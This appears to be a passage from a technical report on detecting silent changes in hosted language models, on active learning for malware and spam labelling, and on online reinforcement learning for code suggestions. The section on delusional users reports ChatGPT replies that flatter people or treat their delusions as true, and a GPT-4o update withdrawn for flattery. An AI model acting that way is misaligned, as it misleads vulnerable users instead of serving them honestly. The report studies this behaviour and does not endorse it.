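A claim that a model has changed therefore needs a baseline. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) recommends a null test, which compares two samples from the same version to see how much they differ by chance. Without one, it is easy to read too much into an odd result. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) report that a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next, which they take as a sign of a silent change in the infrastructure. But they ran each prompt only three to five times, and some of their other prompts passed in one run and failed in another, so chance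 could easily explain the result.

### ChatGPT in March and June 2023

In what is still the best-known study of change in a hosted model, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou gave the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same tasks. The share of GPT-4's code that ran exactly as written fell from 52% to 10%, and GPT-4 got much worse at recognising prime numbers. According to *ChatGPT Ain't What It Used to Be*, both models did slightly better on visual puzzles in June, and GPT-3.5 gave helpful replies to 8% of sensitive questions, up from 2%, while GPT-4 gave them less often than before.

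These gaps are too large to be ordinary randomness. Kaplan notes that the study also measured how often a version's answer changed when the same question was repeated, and got 2.8% and 7.0%.

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected in AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the study had measured GPT-4's behaviour, not its ability. By June, GPT-4 had begun to put extra text around its code. The test only checked whether the whole reply would run as a program, so replies with extra text failed even when the code was correct.

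The result on prime numbers had a different flaw. All 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a model that always answers "prime" would score 100% and one that always answers "not prime" would score 0%, although neither can tell primes from other numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor tested the models on 500 numbers that were not prime. The March version of GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "not prime", while GPT-3.5 switched in the opposite direction, so none of the four versions was good at the task.

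Zou told Scientific American, in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, that it is very hard to say whether either model was getting better or worse in general. But a customer's program that automatically runs GPT-4's code breaks when the format of that code changes, even if the model codes as well as ever.

The study is also weaker evidence of silent updates than people sometimes suggest. Chishti and colleagues write that the drop in runnable code happened without any version change, but Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared two snapshots that OpenAI offered separately. Their comparison shows how much an update can change, but not that a fixed version changed after release.

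### ChatGPT-5, two months apart

Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) came closer to detecting a change in a model whose name stayed the same. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, they tested how ChatGPT treats people with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. Another language model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user for 20 turns, starting from one of 14 opening messages. Graders scored each of ChatGPT's replies for negative behaviour, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true, and for positive behaviour, such as disagreeing or suggesting outside help.

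They ran these tests in early October 2025, using a method borrowed from the SpiralBench benchmark, and compared the results with SpiralBench's mid-August results on the same 14 openings. In August, ChatGPT-5 accessed through the API showed about ten times as much negative behaviour as positive. In October, that ratio was roughly reversed.

GPT-5 itself graded the conversations for this comparison. Human graders, who scored only the October conversations, also found more positive than negative behaviour, but by a factor of 2.6. The size of the reversal is therefore uncertain, especially with only 14 conversations on each date. There is much less doubt that something changed. GPT-4o, whose April 2025 update OpenAI withdrew for being too flattering, scored about the same in August and October, and a difference in how the two teams ran the test would probably have changed its scores too.

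The researchers used gpt-5-chat-latest, which is an alias. OpenAI's documentation describes it as pointing to the snapshot currently used in ChatGPT, so OpenAI never promised that the model behind it would stay the same. The comparison can't show whether new weights, a new system prompt or something else caused the reversal.

Kirgis and colleagues also had research assistants hold the same conversations by hand on the ChatGPT website. GPT-4o's negative score was 7.40 there, against 12.70 through the API. For ChatGPT-5 the gap was small and went the other way (2.26 on the website and 1.95 through the API). OpenAI presents the website and API versions of each as the same model or very nearly so. Routing is one possible explanation. OpenAI had announced that it might pass sensitive conversations from GPT-4o to GPT-5 or a reasoning model, and Kirgis and colleagues saw no indication that this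 happens for API requests. Nearly all researchers test these models through the API, so their results may not reflect what people get on the website.

### How serving faults degraded Claude

A hosted model can get worse without anybody intending to change it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how three faults in the systems that serve Claude lowered the quality of its answers in August and early September of that year.

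The first was a routing error. From 5 August, some short requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had set up for very long documents, and got worse answers. This affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests until 29 August, when a routine change in how Anthropic balanced its traffic sent many more to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Because the system tended to send a user's follow-up messages to the same server as the first, some people got repeated bad answers while others noticed nothing.

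The second fault, a misconfiguration on 25 August, occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so a Thai or Chinese word might turn up in an English reply.

The third bug best shows how hard such problems are to find. To choose each token, Anthropic's software first picked out the most probable candidates with a fast approximate method. On some chips this method sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. A workaround added in December 2024 for a related problem happened to hide the bug. In late August 2025 the engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the problem it was added for. The software then occasionally dropped the most probable token, and the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

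Users complained from early August, but Anthropic began investigating only late in the month. Its benchmarks had not detected the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Because three faults with different symptoms overlapped on different hardware, the complaints did not point to one cause. Willison (2025), a blog entry of 9 September, quotes the company's notice dating the Sonnet 4 routing fault to 5 August, so users had a changed system for about a month without a public explanation. On 12 September, Anthropic added to its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), that the second listed issue had also affected Claude Opus 3.

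Anthropic says that it never lowers model quality because of demand or server load, but this is the company's own account, and outsiders cannot check it.

### Log-probability tracking

User complaints are a slow way to detect a change in a model, and 20-turn conversations with human graders are expensive. Chauvin and colleagues propose a test cheap enough to run every hour. It uses the log probabilities that some APIs return with each token, which are the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to that token and to a few of the likeliest alternatives. These contain much more information than the token alone. If one model gives "yes" a 90% probability and another gives it 60%, both will usually answer "yes", but the difference is immediately visible in their log probabilities.

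The test sends a single letter, "x", and asks for one token in reply. It repeats this $N$ times in each of two periods (10 times in the experiments). Because of the rounding effects described earlier, the log probabilities vary a little from request to request, so the method averages them. If a token is missing from one reply's list, it gets the lowest value on that list. With $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$ as the average log probability of token $i$ in the two periods, and $n$ tokens in all, the statistic is the mean absolute difference:

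$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)} - \bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

Suppose that three tokens have averages of −0.20, −2.10 and −3.50 in the first period and −0.26, −1.80 and −3.60 in the second. The absolute differences are 0.06, 0.30 and 0.10, so their mean, $S$, is about 0.15. A permutation test checks whether this is larger than the usual noise by comparing $S$ with the values it takes when the pooled replies are split at random, as is also done with maximum mean discrepancy.

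To test this method, Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered copies of each of five open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. They trained some copies for 1 to 512 more steps, added random noise to the weights of others, and deleted a fraction of the weights in the rest. They mixed the test prompts with random traffic to reproduce the rounding noise of a busy server. They then compared their method with two others. The first compares the share of correct answers to 100 multiple-choice algebra questions. The second, Model Equality Testing, applies maximum mean discrepancy to 50-token replies to 25 prompts. They scored each method by AUROC, the probability that it gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one.

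| Method | AUROC (95% interval) | Cost of hourly monitoring for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

The costs assume GPT-4.1's prices and one round of prompts an hour. The first two intervals overlap substantially, so the overall scores are not enough to conclude that log-probability tracking is more accurate than the algebra questions. Its advantage is clearer for small changes. It reliably detected the deletion of about 0.1% of a model's weights, whereas the algebra questions required a deletion of about 6% and Model Equality Testing required half. All three methods were less effective at detecting changes from LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to the weights and so changes the model far less at each step. Log-probability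 tracking is also cheap enough that a researcher could monitor a thousand models for a year for about $140.

The main restriction is access to log probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues tried 710 working endpoints (each a model as served by one provider) on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers. Only 164 (23%) returned log probabilities.

### Thirty-seven changes and their causes

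The researchers then monitored 189 endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. They replaced the permutation test with a strict rule that compared each set of 24 readings with the previous 24 and flagged a change only if $S$ was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. The rule flagged 37 suspected changes. Two appeared on both the free and the paid endpoint for the same model, so there may have been only 35 separate events.

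Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, partly because most of the endpoints served such models, but also because those endpoints changed more often. The endpoints run by OpenAI, xAI and Azure had 3 changes in a combined 11.3 years of monitoring, or about one every four years per endpoint, and none of the 3 were at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The other endpoints had 34 changes in 31.5 years, or about one a year each. Published weights are fixed, but each host chooses the precision, chips and software it runs them with, and a change in any of these can change the output.

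Detecting a change does not identify its cause, because new weights, a new level of quantisation and a new chip can all change the log probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues asked four of the companies about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Without confirmation, nobody knows how many of the 37 detections were false alarms or how many changes the strict rule missed.

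Detecting a change also does not show that users were worse off. In one case the probabilities stayed the same and only the text of the tokens changed, probably because the host made a superficial change to how it converts text to tokens. A change could equally have improved the answers.

Log-probability tracking would miss some harmful changes. A prompt consisting of the letter "x" is unlikely to trigger a safety classifier that acts only on dangerous requests, or a router that acts only on sensitive ones. Rare faults are also hard to catch. If an error hits 0.8% of requests at random, as Anthropic's routing error did at first, a window of 24 readings has only an 18% chance of including even one bad reply. The method is best used as a cheap check for deciding when to run the expensive tests.

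### What providers disclose

Outsiders would have less to investigate if providers announced their changes. Abraham and Bucknall's Silent Updates Scorecard uses 29 questions to assess the public documents and APIs of nine companies that serve their own models. The questions include whether customers can pin a model version, whether the changelog mentions changes in behaviour, and whether safety evaluations name the version tested. The average score was 16.4 out of 37 points, or 44.4%. OpenAI scored highest, with 23, and Meta lowest, with 8.

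All nine companies put versions or dates in their models' names, and eight keep a changelog. But only two state which snapshot each alias currently points to, and only two flag changes that matter for safety. Of the seven that also run a chatbot, none discloses which snapshot the chatbot uses.

Most companies publish safety evaluations, but none gave outsiders a way to verify that the model it evaluated is the one it serves. OpenAI's report on GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" but does not match these names to the snapshots offered in the API, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. Anthropic came closest, because it names a fixed snapshot that customers can use, but customers still have to take its word that the weights, system prompt and classifiers behind that name are the ones it evaluated.

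A host can give users a way to check whether a model has changed. Replicate, which hosts other developers' models, labels each version with a content hash, a code calculated from the version's files, so that any change to the files produces a different code. An evaluator who records the hash can check later that the version is identical.

One person did all the scoring. A co-author checked whether the evidence supported each score but did not score the companies independently, so small differences in rank mean little. The Scorecard also measures disclosure, not how often models change, so a company could score well and still change its models every week.

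Abraham and Bucknall propose rules for when a provider must act on a change. The provider would have to evaluate a model again in full if an update shifts its abilities or refusals beyond a set threshold, or adds a dangerous capability. It would have to update the documentation if the model's answers to a large fixed set of prompts drift measurably. It would also have to record any change to components such as the system prompt, classifiers or routing in a public log within a fixed time, whether or not the change had a visible effect.

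Under this scheme, a log of routing changes might have helped users connect Anthropic's surge of bad answers to the change of 29 August. The scheme fits the bug in choosing tokens less well, because the proposed list of components doesn't mention that code, and a fixed set of prompts could have missed an intermittent fault. Abraham and Bucknall also concede that providers might tune their models to the prompts and let them drift elsewhere, and suggest rotating the prompts or keeping some private to counter this.

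Outside checks would still face a legal obstacle. Six of the nine companies have terms of service that forbid benchmarking or restrict competitive uses broadly enough to discourage it. These include Cohere, which has the highest percentage score on the Scorecard, excluding questions that do not apply to it. Abraham and Bucknall therefore want regulators to protect people who test hosted models in good faith for research, audits or public oversight.

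## How does active learning choose which live cases people should label?

Active learning allocates a limited labelling budget by scoring cases with a formula called the acquisition function. The current model processes the incoming cases, an algorithm uses the formula to score each one, and the operator sends the highest-scoring few to people for labelling. The operator then adds the new labels to the training set, updates the model and repeats the process on the next cases.

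Minnei, Manca and colleagues (2026) ran this loop on malware detectors in *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time*. They tested the current detector on each new batch of programs before choosing any from that batch for labelling, so they never tested a detector on programs it had already trained on.

The operator can choose cases from a pool or from a stream. With a pool, the operator stores the new cases, say a day's email, scores them all and picks the 100 with the highest scores. This suits malware analysis, where companies collect suspicious files anyway. With a stream, the algorithm must decide whether to have each case labelled as it arrives, as *Streaming Active Deep Forest for Evolving Data Stream Classification* (2020) explains. It can't rank the case against later ones, so it compares the case's score with a threshold.

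If a spam filter sends people every email below a fixed confidence threshold, drift that makes the filter less confident may use up the day's labelling budget within an hour, while drift that makes it more confident may leave people nothing to label. In 2011, Žliobaitė and colleagues proposed a variable threshold, which falls after each email sent for labelling and rises after each one that isn't. Suppose the threshold starts at 80% and changes by 1% of its value each time. An email classified with 75% confidence goes to a person, and the threshold falls to 79.2%. The next email, at 95%, does not, and the threshold rises back to 80.0%. The survey *Active learning for data streams* (2023) describes a general procedure that adds a cap on total labelling cost and a drift detector.

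### Uncertainty and disagreement

The simplest acquisition functions favour cases about which the model is unsure. Entropy measures this in bits. If the model gives class $c$ the probability $p_c$, the entropy is

$$H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c$$

It is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when every class is equally likely. Margin sampling picks the cases with the smallest gap between the two highest probabilities.

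| Filter's probability of spam | Entropy | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.14 bits | 0.96 |
| 0.60 | 0.97 bits | 0.20 |
| 0.51 | 1.00 bits | 0.02 |

With two classes, entropy and margin rank cases in the same order, because both depend only on how far the probability is from 50%. With three classes, the rankings can differ. An email at 50% spam, 49% newsletter and 1% personal has an entropy of 1.07 bits and a margin of 0.01. One at 40%, 30% and 30% has an entropy of 1.57 bits and a margin of 0.10. Entropy sampling would pick the second email for labeling, and margin sampling would pick the first.

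Neither score separates two reasons for doubt. Perhaps half of all emails with this wording really are spam, in which case one more label adds little. Or perhaps the model has seen too few such emails to know. Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD) looks for the second situation by comparing several plausible versions of the model. A common way to get them is to run one network repeatedly with different random parts switched off. With $\theta$ ranging over the versions,

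$$\mathrm{BALD}(x) = H\big(\mathbb{E}_\theta\,[\,p(y\mid x,\theta)\,]\big) - \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\,H(p(y\mid x,\theta))\,\big]$$

The score is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the separate predictions. If two versions of the model both give an email a 50% chance of being spam, the score is $1 - 1 = 0$. If one version gives another email a 95% chance and the other gives it 5%, the average is still 50%, but each version's prediction has an entropy of only 0.29 bits, so the score is 0.71. Ordinary entropy would treat the two emails as equally useful to label because their average predictions are the same.

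### Choosing a varied batch

The 100 most doubtful emails of the day may include 80 copies of one mailshot, and after the first few labels the rest teach the model very little. Core-set selection avoids this by aiming to cover the range of inputs. It usually works on embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a network represents its inputs internally, in which similar cases tend to lie close together. Starting from the set $S$ of labelled cases, it repeatedly adds the unlabelled case that is farthest from its nearest neighbour in $S$:

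$$x^* = \arg\max_{x \notin S}\; \min_{z \in S}\; \lVert x - z \rVert$$

Suppose the embeddings lie on a line, with labelled cases at 0 and 10 and unlabelled ones at 2, 5 and 16. Their distances to the nearest labelled case are 2, 5 and 6, so core-set selection picks the case at 16 and then the one at 5. The case at 16 could be the first example of a new kind of spam, or a corrupted message that will never recur.

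BADGE (Batch Active learning by Diverse Gradient Embeddings) combines uncertainty with variety. It provisionally treats the model's prediction $\hat y$ as the correct label and calculates how training on that label would push the network's last layer. For a case with embedding $h(x)$, the part of this push that concerns class $c$ is

$$g_c(x) = \big(p_c - \mathbb{1}[c = \hat y]\big)\,h(x)$$

where $\mathbb{1}[c=\hat y]$ is 1 for the predicted class and 0 otherwise. For the three emails in the table, the factor in front of $h(x)$ has a size of 0.02, 0.40 and 0.49. Doubtful cases therefore have long vectors and confident ones have short vectors bunched around zero, while the direction depends on the kind of email. BADGE then picks cases one at a time, with a probability proportional to the squared distance from the nearest vector already picked. A second copy of the same mailshot has almost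 the same vector as the first, so BADGE is unlikely to pick it.

### Confident mistakes and random labels

Uncertainty scores come from the model, so they fail when the model is confidently wrong. Suppose the filter gives each of the fake parcel notices from the earlier example a 2% chance of being spam, which is an entropy of 0.14 bits. If the operator labels 100 emails a day and at least 100 others have a higher entropy, nobody labels the fake notices, and retraining doesn't correct the mistake. BALD doesn't help if every version of the model makes the same mistake, and core-set selection doesn't help if the fake notices lie close to genuine ones that already have labels.

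Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023), in *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*, describe a case where uncertainty sampling failed to select any apps from a ransomware family called Mecor. In June 2014, Mecor made up 47% of the malware that their detectors missed. Both a support vector machine (SVM), a simple classifier that draws one boundary between the classes, and the neural network they had designed misclassified every Mecor app. Uncertainty sampling never selected a Mecor app for the SVM, so its operator would have had no warning, and its F1 score stayed low for the rest of the year. The neural network used an acquisition function based partly on similarity to labelled apps, which selected Mecor apps in June. The network's F1 rose from 83% that month to 94% in July.

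For this reason, it matters whether a model's confidence remains a good guide to its errors. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) proposes testing both this and accuracy as the data drift.

The simplest protection is to label some cases at random, whatever the model's confidence. If the operator labels 20 random emails a day and a new kind of fraud makes up 1% of the traffic, ten days give 200 chances to find it. The probability of labelling at least one example is

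$$1 - 0.99^{200} = 87\%$$

For a problem in 1% of traffic, the chance of finding at least one example reaches 95% after about 15 days. For a problem in 0.1% of traffic, the chance is only 18% within ten days and takes about 150 days to reach 95%. Even in the 1% case, ten days of labelling turns up only two such emails on average, which may be too few to correct a network by themselves. But a person who recognises a new fraud can search for more examples of it.

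*Confidence Decision Trees via Online and Active Learning for Streaming (BIG) Data* (2016) describes two ways to combine random selection with uncertainty in a stream. One adds randomness to the uncertainty threshold, so that people occasionally label cases the model is confident about. The other splits the stream in two at random, then selects cases by uncertainty in one half and at random in the other. *Active Weighted Aging Ensemble for Drifted Data Stream Classification* (2021) mentions an earlier method that also combines the two. The reasoning is sound, but *Modeling and mitigating human annotation errors to design efficient stream processing systems* (2020) hypothesises that random selection helps under drift, and *Mining Drifting Data Streams on a Budget* (2021) assumes that randomised thresholds help after abrupt changes.

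### Estimating accuracy from selected labels

Labels that an algorithm has chosen give a distorted picture of how well the model works. Suppose an email filter gets 18 of 900 easy emails wrong and 40 of 100 doubtful ones, so its true error rate is 5.8%. If people label one in nine of the easy emails and half of the doubtful ones, they will find, on average, 2 mistakes among 100 easy emails and 20 among 50 doubtful ones. The error rate in this labelled set is 22 out of 150, or 14.7%.

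Weighting corrects the estimate. If $q_i$ is the probability that the operator would select case $i$, and $e_i$ is 1 when the model gets it wrong and 0 otherwise, the estimated error rate over $N$ cases is

$$\hat R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{labelled}} \frac{e_i}{q_i}$$

Each mistake on an easy email now counts nine times and each mistake on a doubtful email counts twice, so the estimate is $(2\times 9 + 20 \times 2)/1000 = 5.8\%$. *On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) notes that such weights remove the bias but add variance. Here, finding one more mistake among the easy emails would raise the estimate by 0.9 percentage points. The correction also works only if every case has some chance of being selected. If the operator always takes the 100 highest scores, the rest have $q_i = 0$, and no weight can account for mistakes among them. A separate random sample avoids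 this problem and needs no weights.

The bias also affects drift detectors that count mistakes. Each update changes which cases the model is unsure about, so the labelled stream can change even when the traffic doesn't. *Confidence Decision Trees* recommends splitting the stream partly for this reason, because the half whose cases are randomly chosen for labelling still reflects the real traffic.

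The case for also using the weights in training is less clear. *Importance Weighted Active Learning* (2008) introduced a weighted training method because some active learners may never reach the best possible model, even with unlimited labels. But *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (2021) finds that the bias from unweighted training can hurt simple models such as linear regression but help neural networks generalise. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) also casts doubt on weighting in deep learning. An operator can reasonably train a network on the selected labels without weights and still use weights, or a random sample, to measure its accuracy.

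### How new labels reach the parameters

Full retraining, or a cold start, begins with new random parameters and trains on all the labels, old and new. The old labels can easily outweigh the new ones. Chen and colleagues' first training set had about 30,500 apps, so 200 new ones made up only 0.65% of the next training set and of the weight in the average loss.

Fine-tuning starts from the current parameters instead. It is fast, but a network that trains only on the new cases may become less accurate on old ones. Replay reduces that risk by mixing in stored examples. If half of each training batch is new, the 200 new apps together get 50% of the weight.

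Chen and colleagues used what they call a warm start, which continues from the current parameters but trains on all the old and new apps, so it is in effect fine-tuning with complete replay. They say it helps because the network already fits the old apps well, so these have a low loss and hardly change the parameters, while the newly labelled apps have a high loss and change them more.

The warm start did not improve results in every test. For an ordinary neural network with uncertainty sampling, it gave a higher F1 than the cold start in six of eight combinations of dataset and label budget, by 1 to 3 points. With another acquisition function, which selects apps far from known malware families and harmless apps, the warm start gave a higher F1 in five of eight combinations, but in one of the others its F1 was 68%, compared with 78% for the cold start.

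Stored examples also accumulate. Minnei and colleagues kept all of theirs, but suggest that an operator who runs the loop for years could drop the oldest. Dropping them limits the compute needed for retraining and prevents old examples from outnumbering recent ones.

### Active learning for Android malware

Chen and colleagues tested active learning on two collections of Android apps, one from 2012 to 2018 and the other from 2019 to 2021, each about 90% harmless. They trained a malware detector on the first year of each collection and chose its settings using the following six months. Each month after that, they labelled 50, 100, 200 or 400 apps, updated the detector and tested it on the next month's apps.

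Their neural network learns to place apps from the same malware family very close together, other malware fairly close, and harmless apps far from malware. The acquisition function treats the network's prediction for a new app as that app's label, then compares the app with its nearest labelled neighbours. The app gets a high score and goes to an analyst if the neighbours' labels conflict with the prediction or the network's confidence in it is low.

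The table gives average monthly error rates with 200 labels a month. The baseline is the SVM with uncertainty sampling, usually the best of the older methods.

| Test apps | Method | Malware missed | Harmless apps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–2018 | SVM | 14.1% | 0.86% |
| 2013–2018 | New network | 9.4% | 0.48% |
| 2020–2021 | SVM | 40.3% | 0.37% |
| 2020–2021 | New network | 27.7% | 0.39% |

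In the older collection, a detector that was never updated missed 38% of malware on average. With 50 labels a month on that collection, the new network matched the F1 score of an ordinary network given 400.

Most of the improvement over the SVM came from the network rather than from the choice of which apps to label. On the older collection, the SVM had an F1 of 88.5%. The new network reached 91.5% with ordinary uncertainty sampling and 92.7% with the new acquisition function.

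The results also depend on how researchers test the method. Liu, Caragea and colleagues (2024) reproduced them in *The Impact of Train-Test Leakage on Machine Learning-based Android Malware Detection*, then removed test apps whose features exactly matched those of a training app. The new method still ranked first, but in the newer collection, with 50 labels a month, its F1 lead over the best older method shrank from 15.9 points to 2.6. Such matches do occur in real traffic, although Liu and colleagues argue that an operator can catch known malware by simpler means.

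A successor, *CITADEL* (Haque, Kamol and colleagues, 2025), extended the test to the LAMDA apps described earlier. CITADEL also trains a neural network on unlabelled apps, using the network's own confident predictions as labels. It randomly changes some of each app's features so that the network does not depend on any one of them. Its acquisition function adds three normalised terms, which are higher for apps with a smaller margin, lower confidence and a greater distance from the nearest labelled app. With only two classes, the margin and confidence terms are identical after normalisation, so the function counts the same quantity twice.

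With 400 labels a month, CITADEL missed 9.5% of the malware and flagged 0.3% of the harmless apps in the 2013–2018 data; in LAMDA, it missed 24.0% of the malware and flagged 2.3% of the harmless apps. Without monthly updates, it missed 74.8% of the malware in LAMDA.

Haque and colleagues also re-ran Chen and colleagues' method, keeping the apps used to choose settings out of the retraining data. They got an F1 of 75.6% on the 2020–2021 apps, compared with 85.8% in the original paper. On LAMDA, they report that the method flagged about 90% of harmless apps. That figure may reflect a problem with the set-up, because a plain SVM in the same comparison flagged 92%, whereas the LAMDA detectors that were never updated flagged only a few per cent.

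### Does it beat random selection?

Much research on deep networks suggests that choosing cases carefully gains little over choosing them at random. Munjal, Hayat and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust and Reproducible Active Learning Using Neural Networks*, report that the advantage depends on a particular combination of experimental conditions and is easily lost when they change. When they tuned the networks well and used newer methods to prevent overfitting, every selection method improved, including random selection, and the differences became negligible. A selection method can therefore look better than random selection only because the networks were poorly trained.

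Operators also can't tune an acquisition function as freely as researchers can, because trying several settings on live data can mean paying for several sets of labels. *Does Deep Active Learning Work in the Wild?* (2023) tested eleven methods on eight datasets and found that random selection often outperformed most of them when it accounted for uncertainty about which settings to use. Published gains are also hard to compare because, according to *Deep Active Learning for Computer Vision* (2022), papers report very different results even for random selection.

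Training on the unlabelled cases too may help more than choosing carefully which cases to label. In *An Empirical Study on the Efficacy of Deep Active Learning* (2022), BADGE beat random selection on two standard image collections, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. A method that also trained on the unlabelled images beat random selection by about three times as much as BADGE did on CIFAR-10, and by nearly five times as much on CIFAR-100.

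*An Expanded Benchmark that Rediscovers and Affirms the Edge of Uncertainty Sampling* (2023) defends uncertainty sampling for tabular data, in which each case is a row of separate features, much like the lists of permissions and functions in malware research. The gains for drifting malware can be large. When Haque and colleagues gave their network labels for 400 randomly chosen apps a month, it missed 67% of the malware in LAMDA. When they used margin sampling to choose doubtful apps instead, it missed 26% and flagged fewer harmless apps. Their full set of criteria lowered the missed share only slightly further, to 25%.

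Minnei and colleagues show how much the answer depends on the labeling budget. They used random forests (which combine many decision trees) and SVMs instead of neural networks. The table gives the average F1 of a random forest on Windows programs, with the detection threshold set to flag 1% of harmless programs.

| Share of new programs labelled | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 76.7% | 81.4% | 83.1% | 86.5% |
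| Entropy | 68.3% | 71.4% | 85.3% | 90.4% |
| Core-set | 64.8% | 64.8% | 74.1% | 82.1% |
| BADGE | 78.3% | 81.9% | 86.5% | 90.3% |

The detector's F1 was 66.3% without retraining and 91.4% after retraining with every program labelled. Random selection beat entropy-based selection by 8 to 10 points at the two smallest labelling budgets but did worse at the larger ones. Core-set selection with a 1% or 2% budget gave worse results than not retraining. A likely reason is that a small batch of extreme cases can be unrepresentative and shift the decision boundary in the wrong direction.

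BADGE did better than random selection at every labeling budget, but its lead at 1% and 2% could be due to chance. On Android apps, random forests retrained on cases chosen by entropy, margin or a third uncertainty score had F1 scores up to 2 points apart at the 1% budget, even though all three scores rank two-class cases in the same order. Random selection at 1% did slightly worse on these apps than no retraining. Only a tenth of the apps were malicious, so about nine in ten of those it selected for labeling were harmless.

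Random selection is therefore a strong alternative to uncertainty sampling when labels are very few or the classes are balanced. The case for uncertainty sampling is stronger when the important class is rare and the budget is large enough for a representative batch. Chen and colleagues' main comparisons do not include random selection, so their study cannot show how much their method of choosing apps helped.

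### Delay, annotator error and cost

Experiments usually assume that labels arrive promptly and are correct. Chen and colleagues used antivirus verdicts that had been given years to settle in place of analysts' labels. Haque and colleagues note that antivirus companies can take weeks to agree on a new variant. If an operator selects 20 cases a day and each label takes three weeks, 420 cases are waiting at any time. Until their labels arrive, the model's predictions remain uncertain for the same kinds of case, and the algorithm keeps selecting more of them. *Active learning for data streams* describes a method by Pham and colleagues that simulates the effect of the pending labels to avoid requesting redundant ones, and drops examples that will soon be out of date.

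People also make mistakes, probably more often on the doubtful cases that active learning selects. If each annotator gets 15% of those cases wrong, a majority vote of three cuts the error rate to about 6% if their mistakes are independent, but triples the labeling work. This problem can go unnoticed in published tests that leave out doubtful apps, as the LAMDA data do. Chen and colleagues used a stricter rule for their newer collection, counting an app as malware only if more than 15 antivirus engines flagged it.

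Minnei and colleagues say that active learning can cut labelling by 90% with little loss of accuracy, but the remaining 10% can still be too much to label. Their Windows collection contains 1.5 million programs from two annual releases, or roughly 60,000 a month, so 10% is about 6,000 a month. At the 80 manual reviews a day mentioned earlier, labelling those would take 75 days. Labelling 1% would take seven or eight days, but at that budget random selection did better than selection by entropy.

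The model's own confident predictions can serve as labels without any human work, but retraining on them can spread the model's mistakes. On the Windows programs, retraining on these predictions alone lowered the F1 from 66.3% to between 54.6% and 60.9%. Adding some of them after people had labelled 2% of the programs gave better results than using the human labels alone. *ADAPT* (2025), which combines the model's own labels with 50 human labels a month, describes its gains from the human labels as relatively modest.

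## How does online reinforcement learning update a model from what users do?

Online reinforcement learning updates a model using users' reactions to outputs it has already shown them. Collecting these reactions is cheap and takes minutes or hours, whereas active learning involves buying labels. Reactions are less informative than labels, because a reaction shows how well a user received one output but not what the right output would have been.

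### Policy, action and reward

Cursor's Tab model runs every time a programmer types a character or moves the cursor. The state $s$ is the programmer's code at that moment, and the action $a$ is either a particular suggested edit or no suggestion. The policy $\pi(a\mid s,\theta)$ is the probability that the model, with parameters $\theta$, takes action $a$ in state $s$. When the programmer accepts or rejects a suggestion, Cursor's software turns that reaction into a number, the reward $R(s,a)$.

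Jain illustrates this with a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability $p$, showing it earns on average

$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance therefore has an average reward of +0.15, and one with a 10% chance has an average reward of −0.15. Showing nothing gives a reward of 0, so the break-even point is a 25% chance of acceptance. More generally, rewards of $1-c$ for acceptance and $-c$ for rejection put the break-even point at $c$, so the operator can choose how readily the model interrupts people. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the size of a suggestion and the possibility of jumping elsewhere in the code to suggest more.

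A separate filter could enforce a similar threshold. Jain cites a 2022 analysis by Parth Thakkar, who found that GitHub Copilot, a rival coding assistant, used a small model with 11 features to score each situation and showed no suggestion if the score was below 15%. Cursor wanted Tab itself to stop producing poor suggestions, because the network already represents the code in much more detail than a few features can.

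### One gradient step

Training should raise the average reward, $J(\theta)$. The difficulty is that $J$ depends on how people react, and nobody has a formula for that. The policy gradient theorem gets round the problem:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim P,\;a\sim\pi}\big[\,R(s,a)\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi(a\mid s,\theta)\,\big]$$

The left side gives, for each parameter, the rate at which average reward changes as that parameter changes. On the right, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi(a\mid s,\theta)$ is the direction that makes the action just taken more likely. Standard software can calculate it from the network. Multiplying it by the reward moves the parameters in that direction after a good outcome and in the opposite direction after a bad one. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the states that users produce, $P(s)$, and the actions that the current policy takes. The operator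 only has to observe each reward.

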